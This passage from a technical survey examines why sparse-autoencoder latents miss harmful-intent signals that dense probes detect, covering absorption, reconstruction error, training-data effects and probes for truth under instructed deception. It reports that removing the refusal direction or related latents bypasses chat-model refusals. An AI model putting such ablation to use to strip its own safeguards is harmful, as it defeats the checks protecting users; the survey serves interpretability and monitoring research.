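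When only splitting occurs, each narrow latent fires on all of its own concept, and no general latent remains to have gaps. Splitting and absorption can still produce the same list of missed prompts. Suppose "weapons", "fraud" and "self-harm" each have a latent, and a researcher mistakes the "fraud" latent for a general one. The weapons requests it misses will look like absorbed cases until someone checks what else that latent responds to.

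Composite latents combine concepts that also occur separately, like the "red triangle" latent described earlier. A latent that fires on requests for weapons within a fictional story would not fire on plain requests for weapons. As Martin-Linares and Ling summarise, Leask and colleagues looked for composites by training a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. A meta-SAE can often approximate a latent as a sparse combination of more basic "meta-latents", which suggests that many latents are not basic units.

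Decomposing a latent with a meta-SAE does not show how the latent became composite. An absorbing latent writes p + c, so a meta-SAE could split it into parent and child. A hedged latent would also decompose if the concepts it mixes appear in other latents. And if the model builds its direction for "poison recipe" from directions for "poison" and "recipe", a latent that perfectly matches that direction would decompose in the same way.

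### Do polysemantic latents survive?

*Feature Integration Spaces* (Claflin, AAAI 2026) asserts, citing earlier studies, that SAEs consistently fail to eliminate polysemanticity. Its own experiments concern reconstruction and how latents combine. On a three-billion-parameter model, adding a component that predicts the SAE's error from its latents cut that error by 23%. Claflin proposes that models store relations between concepts in a nonlinear form, which would explain why latents look polysemantic. But the linear part of the added component accounted for 95.5% of the correction, so the result is better evidence that the SAE fitted the activations imperfectly than that nonlinear relations cause polysemantic latents.

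The most direct evidence comes from synthetic data such as Plascencia's, where the true features are known and latents fired far more often than those features did. For real models, researchers mostly rely on how well a written label predicts when a latent fires. The median F1 on GPT-2 Small is a modest 0.6 or so, and Weng and colleagues' labels for safety-related latents also fit only modestly. A latent with several meanings would produce such scores, but so would a poor label. The scores make it likely that many latents do not cleanly represent one concept, but they do not show what fraction is polysemantic.

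### Measuring superposition itself

If researchers could measure how strongly a model compresses its features, they could check whether SAEs do worse where compression is greater. For a single feature, Shi and colleagues list a quantity called feature capacity. With directions of length 1, it is

Cᵢ = 1 / (1 + Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²), summed over all j other than i.

A feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. In the 120-degree arrangement, each of the three features has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔, so their capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions. Their survey also defines a packing degree, the number of features per dimension that a given type of decoder can recover within a given error. Calculating either measure requires knowing the true features, which is possible only in toy models.

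Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, estimate the number of features from an SAE instead. They calculate each latent's share pᵢ of the total activation over many inputs and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four latents with equal shares give F = 4, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% give about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the degree of superposition, and a value above 1 means features must share dimensions. In toy models, the estimated degree had a correlation of 0.94 with the true degree.

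Errors in the SAE also affect the estimate. If every latent split into two that shared its activity equally, F would double without any change in the model. Bereska and colleagues report that the measure converges as the dictionary grows, given suitable regularisation. They also use the same weights for the encoder and decoder, which can prevent absorption. But the measure still could not provide an independent check on whether superposition makes the SAE fail. It also describes a whole layer and cannot isolate harmful intent.

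### Expected signatures

The table lists how each cause should affect a latent that a researcher has labelled with a concept. These predictions follow from the toy models and calculations above, and several causes may affect a real latent at once.

| Cause | Errors of the main latent | Encoder and decoder directions | Worse with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorption | Misses tied to particular children, few false alarms | Encoder turned away from the child, decoder clean; the child's latent also writes the general direction | Wide dictionary, low L0 |
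| Polysemanticity | False alarms on unrelated concepts | Both respond to several concepts | Depends on its origin |
| Interference | Misses and false alarms in varied contexts | May both be as good as one linear reading allows | Larger overlaps, more or stronger active features |
| Hedging | False alarms on positively correlated concepts, weak response alongside negatively correlated ones | Same contamination in both | Narrow dictionary |
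| L0 too low | As for hedging, but across most latents; absorption where features are nested | Decoder directions overlap more with one another | Greater distance from the true L0 |
| Splitting | Misses on everything outside one narrow kind | Clean, but for the narrow concept | Wide dictionary |
| Composite latent | Misses when one of the combined concepts occurs alone | Decoder combines several concepts | Stronger pressure for sparsity |

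Several of these overlap. Negative hedging can look like absorption, because the latent doesn't fire when a particular other concept is present. To tell them apart, one can check whether the main latent's decoder has the same negative component and whether another latent writes the missing direction. Checking only the other latent's decoder is not enough, because a child's latent that absorbs its parent and a latent that hedges between two correlated concepts both contain a direction that doesn't belong to their label.

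False alarms can also have more than one cause. Hedging is one way a latent becomes polysemantic, and the main sign of it is that the extra concepts tend to occur with the labelled one in the SAE's training data. Interference can also cause repeated false alarms on one concept if that concept's direction happens to be close to the latent's. In that case the latent may represent its own feature correctly, and the overlap is in the model.

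## Unexplained variance in the reconstruction

All the causes in the table above concern how an SAE divides directions among its latents. If a concept's direction ends up in the reconstruction error instead, better labels for the latents will not recover the concept.

### An average over directions and inputs

The percentage of explained variance is an average over directions, weighted by the variance along each, so directions along which activations vary little hardly affect it. Suppose 0.1% of the activations' total variance lies along the direction of harmful intent. An SAE could explain 90% of the total and still lose most of the variance along that direction.

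| | Variance | Error | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-intent direction | 1 | 0.8 | 20% |
| All other directions | 999 | 99.2 | 90.07% |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

If the SAE reconstructed the harmful-intent direction perfectly and everything else as before, its score would rise to 90.08%. If it lost the direction completely, the score would fall to 89.98%. The residual stream of Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions, so the average direction carries about 0.028% of the variance. A direction like this one, with 0.1%, carries more than three times the average.

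Even along a single direction, the share of variance left unexplained is an imperfect measure of how much a detector loses. If an SAE always halves the deviation from the mean along that direction, a quarter of the variance there is unexplained, but a probe trained on the reconstruction can compensate by doubling its weight. Suppose instead that the direction represents a rare harmful concept, and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly on three quarters of the prompts that contain it but omits it from the rest. The unexplained share is again about a quarter, but a quarter of the harmful prompts now look harmless along that direction.

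The percentage is also an average over inputs, usually ordinary text. According to *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), inputs unlike the training data need more active latents and often have a larger reconstruction error. In GPT-2, for example, adding typos to a text activated spurious latents. A good score on web text is therefore weak evidence of good reconstruction on jailbreaks. Consistent with this, probes that Smith and colleagues trained on reconstructions lost far more accuracy on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones.

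Variance is also a poor measure of how much a direction affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment by Braun and colleagues in which the direction with the highest variance had no effect on the output after the first token position, yet an ordinary SAE used 593 latents for it. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output used two. Conversely, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) isolated a component that held only 6–7% of the variance of typical concept vectors. When they replaced this component with that of another concept, the other concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they replaced the rest of the vector. That result comes from a proprietary model, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

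### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. They assume that an activation is a sum of sparse features plus a dense component, meaning anything that does not fit into a few directions. If the SAE has learned some of the features, the error has three parts:

a − â = (features without a latent) + (dense component) + (error introduced by the SAE).

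The introduced error is the difference between what the learned features contribute to the activation and what their latents write.

These parts of the error should differ in how well a linear function of the activation can predict them. If a direction w is perpendicular to everything the SAE has learned, the error contains (w·a)w, a linear function of the activation a. A latent that switches on or off at a threshold causes errors that no linear function can match exactly. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted a linear map from activations to errors and called the part this map could not predict the nonlinear error.

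The experiments used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with about 247,000 activations from general text. The map was fitted on 150,000 of these and tested on the rest. Depending on the SAE, it predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, averaged over coordinates. The squared length of the error was easier to predict, with 70% to 95% of its variance explained. One possible explanation is shrinkage, since these reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations. But a map that only corrected for shrinkage would predict vectors pointing in the same direction as the activation, and the actual predictions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with it.

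The researchers also trained new SAEs separately on the linear and nonlinear parts of one SAE's error, which were about equally large. The SAE trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. This suggests that the nonlinear part contains fewer features still to be learned, though the differences are modest. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size.

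The three-part interpretation is less certain than these measurements. To check it, Engels and colleagues used SAE reconstructions as artificial activations and added known amounts of noise, either to the activations or to the SAE's output. Their estimates of the dense and introduced parts correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But the method did not work on activations built from random directions. Shi and colleagues add that an average over coordinates is not a share of the total error variance, and that linearly predictable error need not consist of interpretable features.

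If the SAE has no latent for harmful intent, the missing direction should be mainly in the linear part of the error, where a dense probe could still find it. No one has reported how much of the direction is in that part.

### Larger dictionaries

At the middle layers that Engels and colleagues studied most closely, widening the dictionary at a fixed L0 reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error roughly constant. The nonlinear error did fall when more latents could be active at once. Larger SAEs also tended to have high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

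For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Shi and colleagues quote the curve that Engels and colleagues fitted to the unexplained share of variance, where D is the number of latents:

0.186 + 2.708 · D^(−0.317).

This gives about 31% unexplained variance for 16,384 latents and 22% for a million. The curve never falls below 18.6%, and halving the amount above that limit requires about nine times as many latents. However, the limit is an extrapolation beyond the SAEs measured, and no one has proved that a better method couldn't go below it. Smith and colleagues ran their harmful-intent experiment at the same layer of the chat version of this model, so their SAEs may well have left a similar share of variance unexplained.

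Shi and colleagues warn against attributing the constant to superposition. The known lower bounds on interference apply to recovering features linearly, whereas an SAE is nonlinear and its error is measured on the activation. Widening the dictionary also does not change how many features the model packs into its dimensions.

### Errors and random noise of equal size

In 2024, Wes Gurnee found that replacing an activation in GPT-2 with its SAE reconstruction changed the next-token probabilities much more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Reconstruction errors therefore seemed unusually damaging, and researchers called them pathological.

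Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, confirmed the result but questioned the comparison. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, but the random errors were spread evenly across all directions, so they fell largely where activations hardly vary. Lee and Heimersheim instead used the difference between two activations from other texts, or between two artificial activations with realistic means and correlations. Most of the gap then disappeared. At layer 6, SAE errors had almost the same effect as the perturbations made from artificial activations, although the match varied considerably between layers.

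This makes the errors look less mysterious, but they may still be a problem for a detector. Errors that resemble differences between real activations lie in directions that the model uses, which could include the direction of a concept. At layer 6, errors from ordinary SAEs with a lower L0 also had a stronger effect when Lee and Heimersheim scaled them to the same length.

*Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports a related gap between real activations and those assembled from SAE latents. Real activations are surrounded by a plateau, where small changes barely affect the model's output. The assembled activations lacked this plateau, even when their statistics and geometry more closely matched those of real ones. Real activations evidently have some structure that a simple collection of latents does not reproduce.

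### Three meanings of "dark matter"

Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" to mean unexplained variance in activations. Shi and colleagues point out that other researchers have used the term for two more quantities, neither of which can be converted into unexplained variance.

Circuit tracing maps how information flows from a prompt to the model's output. It replaces MLP blocks with transcoders, sparse networks that imitate a block's computation, and adds "error nodes" for whatever the transcoders get wrong. In an 18-layer model studied by Ameisen and colleagues, with cross-layer transcoders, 39% of the influence, weighted by strength, ran through error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer and the same total number of latents, it was 63%. Part of the difference may come from path length, which averaged 2.3 steps with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with separate ones, since a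 shorter path has fewer chances to include an error node.

The other quantity is the share of prompts without a satisfactory explanation. Lindsey and colleagues judged that they had gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

An SAE could score well on all of these measures and still leave harmful intent out of its reconstruction, but they do show that the error can affect behaviour. For instance, Marks and colleagues found that removing the residual-stream error nodes from a circuit severely degraded its performance.

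### Rare features, weak features and shrinkage

A short calculation shows why an SAE might leave a feature in the error. Suppose a feature has its own perpendicular direction, occurs on a share q of tokens and always has strength x. With an L1 penalty of λ, the best value for its latent is x − λ/2, and having that latent lowers the average loss by

q(x − λ/2)²,

provided that x is greater than λ/2. Otherwise the latent is better off silent.

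A larger dictionary therefore helps with rare features but not with weak ones. A rare feature has a small q, so latents go to more common features first, but a large enough dictionary eventually has room for it. If a feature is weaker than λ/2, giving it its own latent would not lower the loss at any dictionary width. Similarly, in a TopK SAE, a weak feature may never rank among the k strongest on a token. Raising k would help with this, but enlarging the dictionary would not.

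Larger dictionaries appear to pick up features that smaller ones miss. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues transferred latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one, choosing those unlike any the smaller one already had, and reduced the squared error by about 10%. In synthetic tests with a few common features and many rare ones, almost all the features SAEs recovered were among the most frequent.

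The same calculation explains shrinkage. The latent's best value is λ/2 below the feature's strength, so λ/2 of the direction remains in the error every time the latent fires. With λ = 0.5 and a strength of 1, the latent has a value of 0.75 and leaves 0.25 in the error. Adding latents does not reduce this error, but replacing the L1 penalty with TopK or JumpReLU removes most of it. Shrinkage does little harm to a detector because the latent still fires.

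Other fitting errors come from the encoder, which may choose the wrong latents or give them the wrong values. Engels and colleagues kept the decoders of several SAEs and replaced each encoder with a step-by-step search limited to the same number of active latents. This cut unexplained variance by 3–5% but left the nonlinear error almost unchanged, so a poor encoder is unlikely to be the main source of that error. Latents that never fire are another problem because they make a dictionary smaller in practice than its nominal width.

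### Dense and curved structure

Some of the activation may have no sparse description. If a component varies along many directions at once, an SAE would need many active latents per token to reconstruct it, so training for sparsity favors leaving much of it out.

Gao and colleagues needed a constant term to describe how reconstruction error falls with dictionary width. They suggested that activations contain unstructured noise, and tested SAEs on random Gaussian data of the same dimension. The fitted exponent for width was about −0.04 on the Gaussian data and −0.26 on GPT-2 activations, so doubling the dictionary lowers the error, excluding the constant, by about 3% and 16% respectively. More latents would therefore barely reduce the error from a component that resembles Gaussian noise.

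In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found that representations from different models agree more on common words than on rare ones. They propose that a representation contains estimation noise, which shrinks as a word appears more often in training. If they are right, some unexplained variance is noise that an SAE doesn't need to reproduce, and there is more of it on rare words.

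For curved structure, by contrast, adding latents quickly reduces the error, but any single latent then misses more of the concept. Suppose a model represents the days of the week or the hours of the day as positions on a circle, and an SAE covers the circle with evenly spaced latents, one active at a time. The average squared error is about 5% of the squared radius with eight latents and 1.3% with 16, but each of the 16 covers a smaller arc. Bhalla and colleagues report a similar pattern for curved representations in Llama 3.1 8B, where explained variance kept rising long after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions that contained the curve.

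### Massive activations

In many language models, a few coordinates take extremely large values on certain tokens, often the first. These massive activations help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention regardless of their content. Massive activations can also make the first principal component account for most of the variance.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much this distorts the usual score. Their SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the first component unexplained. Because the score is a weighted average, if the first component carries a share s of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − s) times the reported unexplained share. This factor is about 33 for GPT-2, where s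 is 0.97, and was about 890 for Qwen.

Massive activations also take up latents. One latent could reconstruct the first component, but the TopK SAEs typically used between 38 and 106. Each was only partly aligned with the component, and their other contributions cancelled out. On tokens with massive activations in three of the models, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with the first component, leaving almost none for anything else about the token. When Delisle and Tan doubled the dictionary width on GPT-2, the SAE still used a median of 64 latents for the first component.

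Removing the component before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards did lower the unexplained share of the remaining variance, by 34% in Qwen and by 1–5% in the other models. It had little effect on detection. In k-sparse probing with 20 latents on four text-classification tasks, average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

The distortion depends on how researchers prepare the activations. In the original Gemma Scope SAEs, the unexplained share of variance outside the first component is typically only 2–5% higher than the overall unexplained share, whereas in Gemma Scope 2 it is about twice as high. The harmful-intent experiment used SAEs from the original collection, so massive activations probably hide little of their error. Even without the first component, however, the unexplained share is an average over thousands of directions, so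 a failure to reconstruct harmful intent could still go unnoticed.

### How absorption differs, and where the two meet

Ideal absorption adds no reconstruction error, because the child latent's decoder direction also includes the parent feature's direction. But when a feature is entirely in the error, no latent reconstructs its direction, so a probe on the reconstruction can detect the concept only through other features that co-occur with it.

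Researchers cannot use total explained variance to distinguish these cases, because losing a low-variance direction also barely changes it. In both cases, they would see a good score and either a latent for harmful intent that misses some prompts or no such latent.

Real SAEs can combine the two problems. Full absorption makes the reconstruction less accurate when the strengths of parent and child vary independently, as calculated earlier. If those strengths have equal variance, half of the variance in the parent's strength on those inputs becomes reconstruction error, although the parent's presence remains visible. Partial absorption can have a similar effect in a JumpReLU SAE. If the threshold sets the parent's latent to zero, the remainder that the latent would have supplied also becomes error.

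Absorption can also reduce unexplained variance. When the general latent doesn't activate on an input that contains its feature, another latent can activate in its place and represent a different feature. Reconstruction then improves because the general latent has become less complete. Similarly, Shi and colleagues note that in SAEBench, wider dictionaries reconstructed activations better in every design, despite their higher absorption.

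A general feature such as harmful intent may be too weak to get a latent of its own, yet latents for specific harms can include its direction with little increase in loss. The reconstruction would then preserve harmful intent for the kinds of request that have a specific latent and lose it for the others. This loss would again come from a missing latent rather than absorption. It would fit the losses that Smith and colleagues measured on reconstructions, but those could equally come from a larger reconstruction error on unusual text, or from a probe that relied on patterns specific to its training prompts.

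## Training data, rare concepts and concepts without a single direction

Two causes other than absorption and superposition may explain why an SAE lacks a latent for harmful intent. Its training text may contain too few harmful requests for such a latent to form, which better training data would fix. Alternatively, the language model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the dense probe succeeds by adding up many other features, and better training data would not give the SAE the missing latent.

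### The refusal direction

Most of the evidence on training data concerns refusal, which is closely related to harmful intent. Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction in the residual stream controls whether a chat model refuses. They computed it by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones. Removing this direction from the activations prevents refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse even harmless requests.

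Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, tested whether SAEs find this direction. They trained two SAEs on a middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, a very small chat model. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 400 million tokens, one using the Pile, a large text collection that the researchers treat as web text, and the other using LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chatbot conversations.

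On chat data, the SAE trained on conversations explained 81% of the variance and the one trained on web text explained 75%. The difference was much larger for the refusal direction, which one latent from the chat SAE approximated at least as well as 32 latents from the web-text SAE. Removing the direction of the chat SAE's best latent from the activations bypassed refusals slightly more often than removing the refusal direction itself.

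The chat SAE's top latent fired mainly on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, whereas the closest match in the web-text SAE often fired on or near words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suggest that web text often mentions harm but seldom contains harmful instructions, so a latent for such instructions would not be useful enough to include in the dictionary. A detector built on the web-text latent would probably wrongly flag news reports and miss harmful requests that avoid alarming words.

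The researchers trained two more SAEs on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. The one trained on conversations reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with web text, so the text mattered more here than the model version. But they trained only one SAE for each combination of model and text, so chance differences between runs may explain part of the result.

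Krzyzanowski had already noticed that the refusal direction is spread over many latents in a Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 2B, so the problem is not limited to Qwen. For harmful intent, though, chat data closed only about half of the gap to the dense probe, and Smith and colleagues saw no clear further gain from adding the probes' own training prompts. Adding those prompts should have helped if the rest of the gap existed because harmful requests are rare, though the fine-tuning may have been too short or the measurements too noisy to show it.

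### Frequency and dictionary size

Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2024 that whether a dictionary contains a concept depends closely on how often the concept occurs in the training data, and that rarer concepts require larger dictionaries. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) cites an example from that work. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough, but Templeton's team found latents for only about 60% of them in an SAE with 34 million latents.

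A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose that all concepts are equally strong and that the second most common occurs half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Latents go to the most common concepts first, so the dictionary size needed to cover a concept is inversely proportional to its frequency. If the most common concept occurs on one token in ten, a dictionary of 32,768 latents covers concepts down to those that occur about once in 330,000 tokens. A concept that occurs once in ten million tokens would need a dictionary of a million latents. In chat data where the same concept occurred once in 100,000 tokens, 10,000 latents would be enough.

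Real dictionaries would have to be larger, because they also use latents to split common concepts into narrower ones. Even a larger dictionary may miss the rare concept in this example, because the concept would occur only 40 times in 400 million tokens of web text, which gives a latent few examples to learn from.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby trained SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and 9B using only medical data, about 195,000 questions and answers totalling roughly 50 million tokens. These SAEs explained about 15–20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs at the same L0, and a linear map from the activations could predict less of their error. Some latents corresponded to specific medical concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. The result suggests that general-purpose SAEs miss many features that a specialised SAE can learn.

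The study did not cover safety-relevant concepts, and better reconstruction of medical text does not show that each latent fires in every case it should. Specialised training could make absorption worse. With fewer topics to cover, a dictionary of the same width has more room for narrow latents, which absorb general features. An SAE trained mainly on harmful requests might therefore gain both a general latent for harmful intent and the specific latents that stop it from firing.

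### Base-model latents in chat models

Many public SAEs were trained on base models, but researchers often apply them to chat models. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects unexplained variance. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using general text. Switching to chat data increased unexplained variance by about 5%, and also switching to the chat model added another 2–3%. The increase was small for the Qwen models, perhaps because their base versions had already been trained on many conversations.

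The reconstructions remained fairly good, but harmful prompts activated mostly different latents in the base and chat models. In Gemma 2 2B, Galichin and colleagues selected the 64 latents whose mean activation increased most from harmless to harmful instructions, once using the base model's activations and once using the chat model's. Only five latents were in both sets. The researchers conclude that chat training mostly changes when existing features are active, which they call feature drift, and creates few new features.

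Searching for safety-relevant latents by label can miss useful ones. A label based on a base model's text may not mention harm, even if the latent fires on harmful requests in the chat model.

However, even the latent closest to the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it. The best combination of all 64 latents reached 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length (0.51² ≈ 0.26). Removing that combination from the activations still reduced the share of safe responses to harmful instructions from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the refusal direction itself.

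The causal result supports feature drift, but the missing three quarters could be due to a direction that the SAE never learned. That direction could be new in the chat model, or it could have been in the base model but too rare in general text for the SAE to learn a latent for it. Kissane and colleagues' base-model SAE succeeded when trained on conversations, which makes the second possibility more likely, at least for Qwen.

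### Harmful intent as a sum of other concepts

Better data cannot produce a latent for a feature that the model doesn't have. The model may represent danger, illegality, violence, secrecy and the form of a request separately, without combining them into a single feature for harmful intent. A dense probe could detect harmful intent anyway by giving each of these a suitable weight. Smith and colleagues accept that in this case the SAE might be working as intended.

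Suppose a model has 100 independent signals of harmful intent, each averaging 0.44 standard deviations higher on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. If the signals are normally distributed, their sum has an AUROC of 0.999, about the same as the real dense probe. A perfect SAE would have one latent per signal. A probe limited to 20 of those latents would reach only 0.92, and the best single latent would reach 0.62.

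Such a sum would also generalise well. If one in five signals became uninformative on unfamiliar prompts, the AUROC of the full sum would fall only to 0.994, while that of the 20-latent probe would fall to about 0.87. As Smith and colleagues noted, the dense probe's success on new datasets is evidence against a fuzzily defined category. It is not evidence against a combination of many well-defined concepts.

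The example does not fully match the experiment. In the experiment, k-sparse probes were almost perfect on familiar prompts with 20 latents or fewer, so a few signals must have been much stronger than the others on those prompts and lost strength on unfamiliar (OOD) ones. The composite explanation also cannot account for the whole gap, because the probe trained on SAE reconstructions did noticeably worse on unfamiliar prompts, and a perfect SAE would lose nothing in its reconstruction.

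Studies of refusal suggest that whether a concept has a single direction may depend on the layer. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* traces the refusal direction back to earlier layers and finds interpretable features there that vary with the content of the prompt. A concept can thus be spread over several features at one layer and have its own direction at a later one. An SAE trained on the earlier layer would not learn a single latent for the whole concept.

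Being able to switch refusal on or off with one direction doesn't show that the model has a single feature for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares several kinds of refusal and non-compliance and finds that their directions differ geometrically. Yet steering along any of them has much the same effect, making the model refuse more often, including on harmless prompts.

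### Concepts with more than one dimension

Some concepts may need several dimensions even though they are not sums of simpler concepts. The days of the week, arranged on a circle, are one example. Truth may be another, because Bürger and colleagues found that a model represents it differently in affirmative and negated statements.

A simplified version shows the consequences for an SAE. Suppose that g and h are perpendicular directions, and that true and false statements have the following activations.

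| | Affirmative | Negated |
|---|---|---|
| True | g + h | g − h |
| False | −g − h | −g + h |

A dense probe along g classifies all four kinds of statement correctly. An SAE could use separate latents for g, −g, h and −h, but then two would be active on every statement. With one latent for each cell of the table, only one is active and the reconstruction is still perfect, so training for sparsity favours this arrangement. No latent then represents truth in general, and the best single latent detects only half of the true statements. If harmful intent looks different in a direct request and in a fictional story, an SAE could split it in the same way.

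This is not absorption, because no general latent has lost part of its coverage. The dense probe also depends on varied training data. If it were trained only on affirmative statements, it would learn the direction g + h and output zero on every negated statement.

### Decodable directions and what the model uses

A probe may read a direction that the model does not use. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined this with a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B IT and a Gemma Scope SAE at layer 20, the same model and layer as in the harmful-intent experiment. They gave the model factual statements and instructed it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively.

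The researchers ranked the latents by how closely their decoder directions aligned with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only 22 latents were in the top 200 of both rankings. They then removed different parts of the activation and counted how often the answer changed.

| Removed from the activation | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Entire probe direction | 18.1% |
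| 16 latents that contribute most to the probe's reading, given how strongly they fire | 17.6% |
| 16 latents ranked highly by both methods | 12.1% |
| 16 latents most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% |

Despite the paper's title, the probe direction clearly affects behaviour here. The result is that alignment with the probe direction alone is a poor way to find the latents that matter, because an aligned latent can hardly ever fire. Removing 54 latents that ranked highly by both methods changed up to 27% of answers. In one test with 16 such latents, 86 of the 90 changes were from "True" to "False", so the intervention biased the answers without making the model more honest.

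Tiwari and colleagues studied one behaviour in one model, and nobody has run the same test on harmful intent. If the dense probe's direction had no effect on the model's behaviour, a missing latent would matter less for explaining that behaviour, but it would still matter to an overseer who wants to detect harmful requests. It would also still be a gap in the SAE, because SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction of activations whether or not the model uses the information in them.

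### What sparse probing tests

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected to treating the harmful-intent experiment as a test of SAEs. He argued that even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly into understandable concepts, a probe restricted to a few latents might not generalise much better than a dense probe. He thinks the experiment tests whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few reasonable concepts, and that if they don't, this would be a limitation of interpretability in general. He thinks a fairer test of SAEs would have people use their understanding of the latents to choose which ones a probe may use.

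Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, replied that the experiment was only one of several reasons for his pessimism. Others included failures on further tasks and known defects such as absorption and missing features. He would have been satisfied if SAE probes had done slightly worse than dense ones. He argued that a large gap implies the SAEs did not find the right concepts, either because harmful intent "isn't a true concept" or because the SAEs are poor.

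Marks's argument is a good reason not to expect SAE probes to win, since the 100-signal example shows that they can lose badly even with a perfect dictionary. It also limits Nanda's inference, because his first possibility, that harmful intent is not a true concept, would not be a defect of the SAE. But the argument does not apply to the probe trained on reconstructions. That probe did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which is evidence about SAEs specifically, and Marks himself accepts poor reconstruction as a reason to think less of them.

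According to another comment in the same discussion, the model may have its own concept of harmful intent, slightly different from the one in the benchmarks. A latent that matched the model's concept perfectly would then make errors when scored against the benchmark labels, while a dense probe could adapt to those labels. In the comment's example, the two concepts have a correlation of 0.98. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, they would disagree on only 1% of cases, and the latent could still have an AUROC of 0.99. A mismatch this small would not explain why single latents usually did so much worse than the dense probe. The comment's suggested alternative is to predict the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

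### A missing latent or a missing feature

If one SAE has no general latent for a feature, that is weak evidence that the model lacks the feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* found that SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights can learn largely different latents. For one part of Llama 3 8B, such SAEs shared only 30% of about 131,000 latents. Good reconstruction does not rule out missed features either, since the SAEs in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* explained about 71% of the variance but missed most of the known features.

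A better test would be to train a dense probe on the model's activations for some kinds of harm, such as weapons and self-harm, and test it on others, such as fraud. Each set would need harmless prompts on the same topics, so that the probe could not rely on topic alone. If the probe failed on fraud but one trained on fraud succeeded, this would suggest that the model represents the harms separately. If so, an SAE with a latent for each harm would not be missing a general harm feature.

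If the probe did transfer, it might be detecting a general feature for harmful intent, or it might be adding up components that all these harms share, such as danger and illegality. To separate these possibilities, the harmful and harmless prompts would also have to match on those components and differ only in what the user wants. A probe that adds up the components would then give both groups similar scores, while a probe that detects intent would still distinguish them.

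The innocuous prompts that Smith and colleagues built around harmful requests partly address this. In the OOD set, these prompts asked the model to repeat the request in capitals or find synonyms for its key words. The dense probe must have used more than alarming words to do so well on this set. But most of these prompts asked the model to work on the request as text, so the probe could have learned to combine signs of harm with a separate feature for text-editing tasks.

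If a general signal survived the matched test, retraining could show whether the original SAE had failed to learn it. Researchers would train several SAEs with different starting weights on data rich in harmful requests, leaving out some kinds of harm. If a similar latent appeared in several of these SAEs and fired on the omitted kinds of harm but not on the matched harmless prompts, that would show that the feature could be learned and that the original SAE lacked a latent for it.

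## Assigning missed detections to their causes

Training several new SAEs to test one explanation takes a lot of compute. A method that needs less is to collect prompts on which a dense probe detects harmful intent but the main latent does not fire, then find which part of the SAE's output, or its error, contains the probe's evidence. Researchers have published the parts of such a procedure separately, for spelling, truth and reward hacking. The procedure below combines them, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

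### Splitting the probe's score

Let w be the direction of the dense probe. An activation is the SAE's reconstruction plus its error, so the probe's score, before its offset, splits into

w·a = w·b_dec + Σ fⱼ(w·dⱼ) + w·e, summed over all latents j,

where fⱼ is the value of latent j, dⱼ is its decoder direction and e is the reconstruction error a − â. This is an identity, so it holds for a bad SAE as well as a good one.

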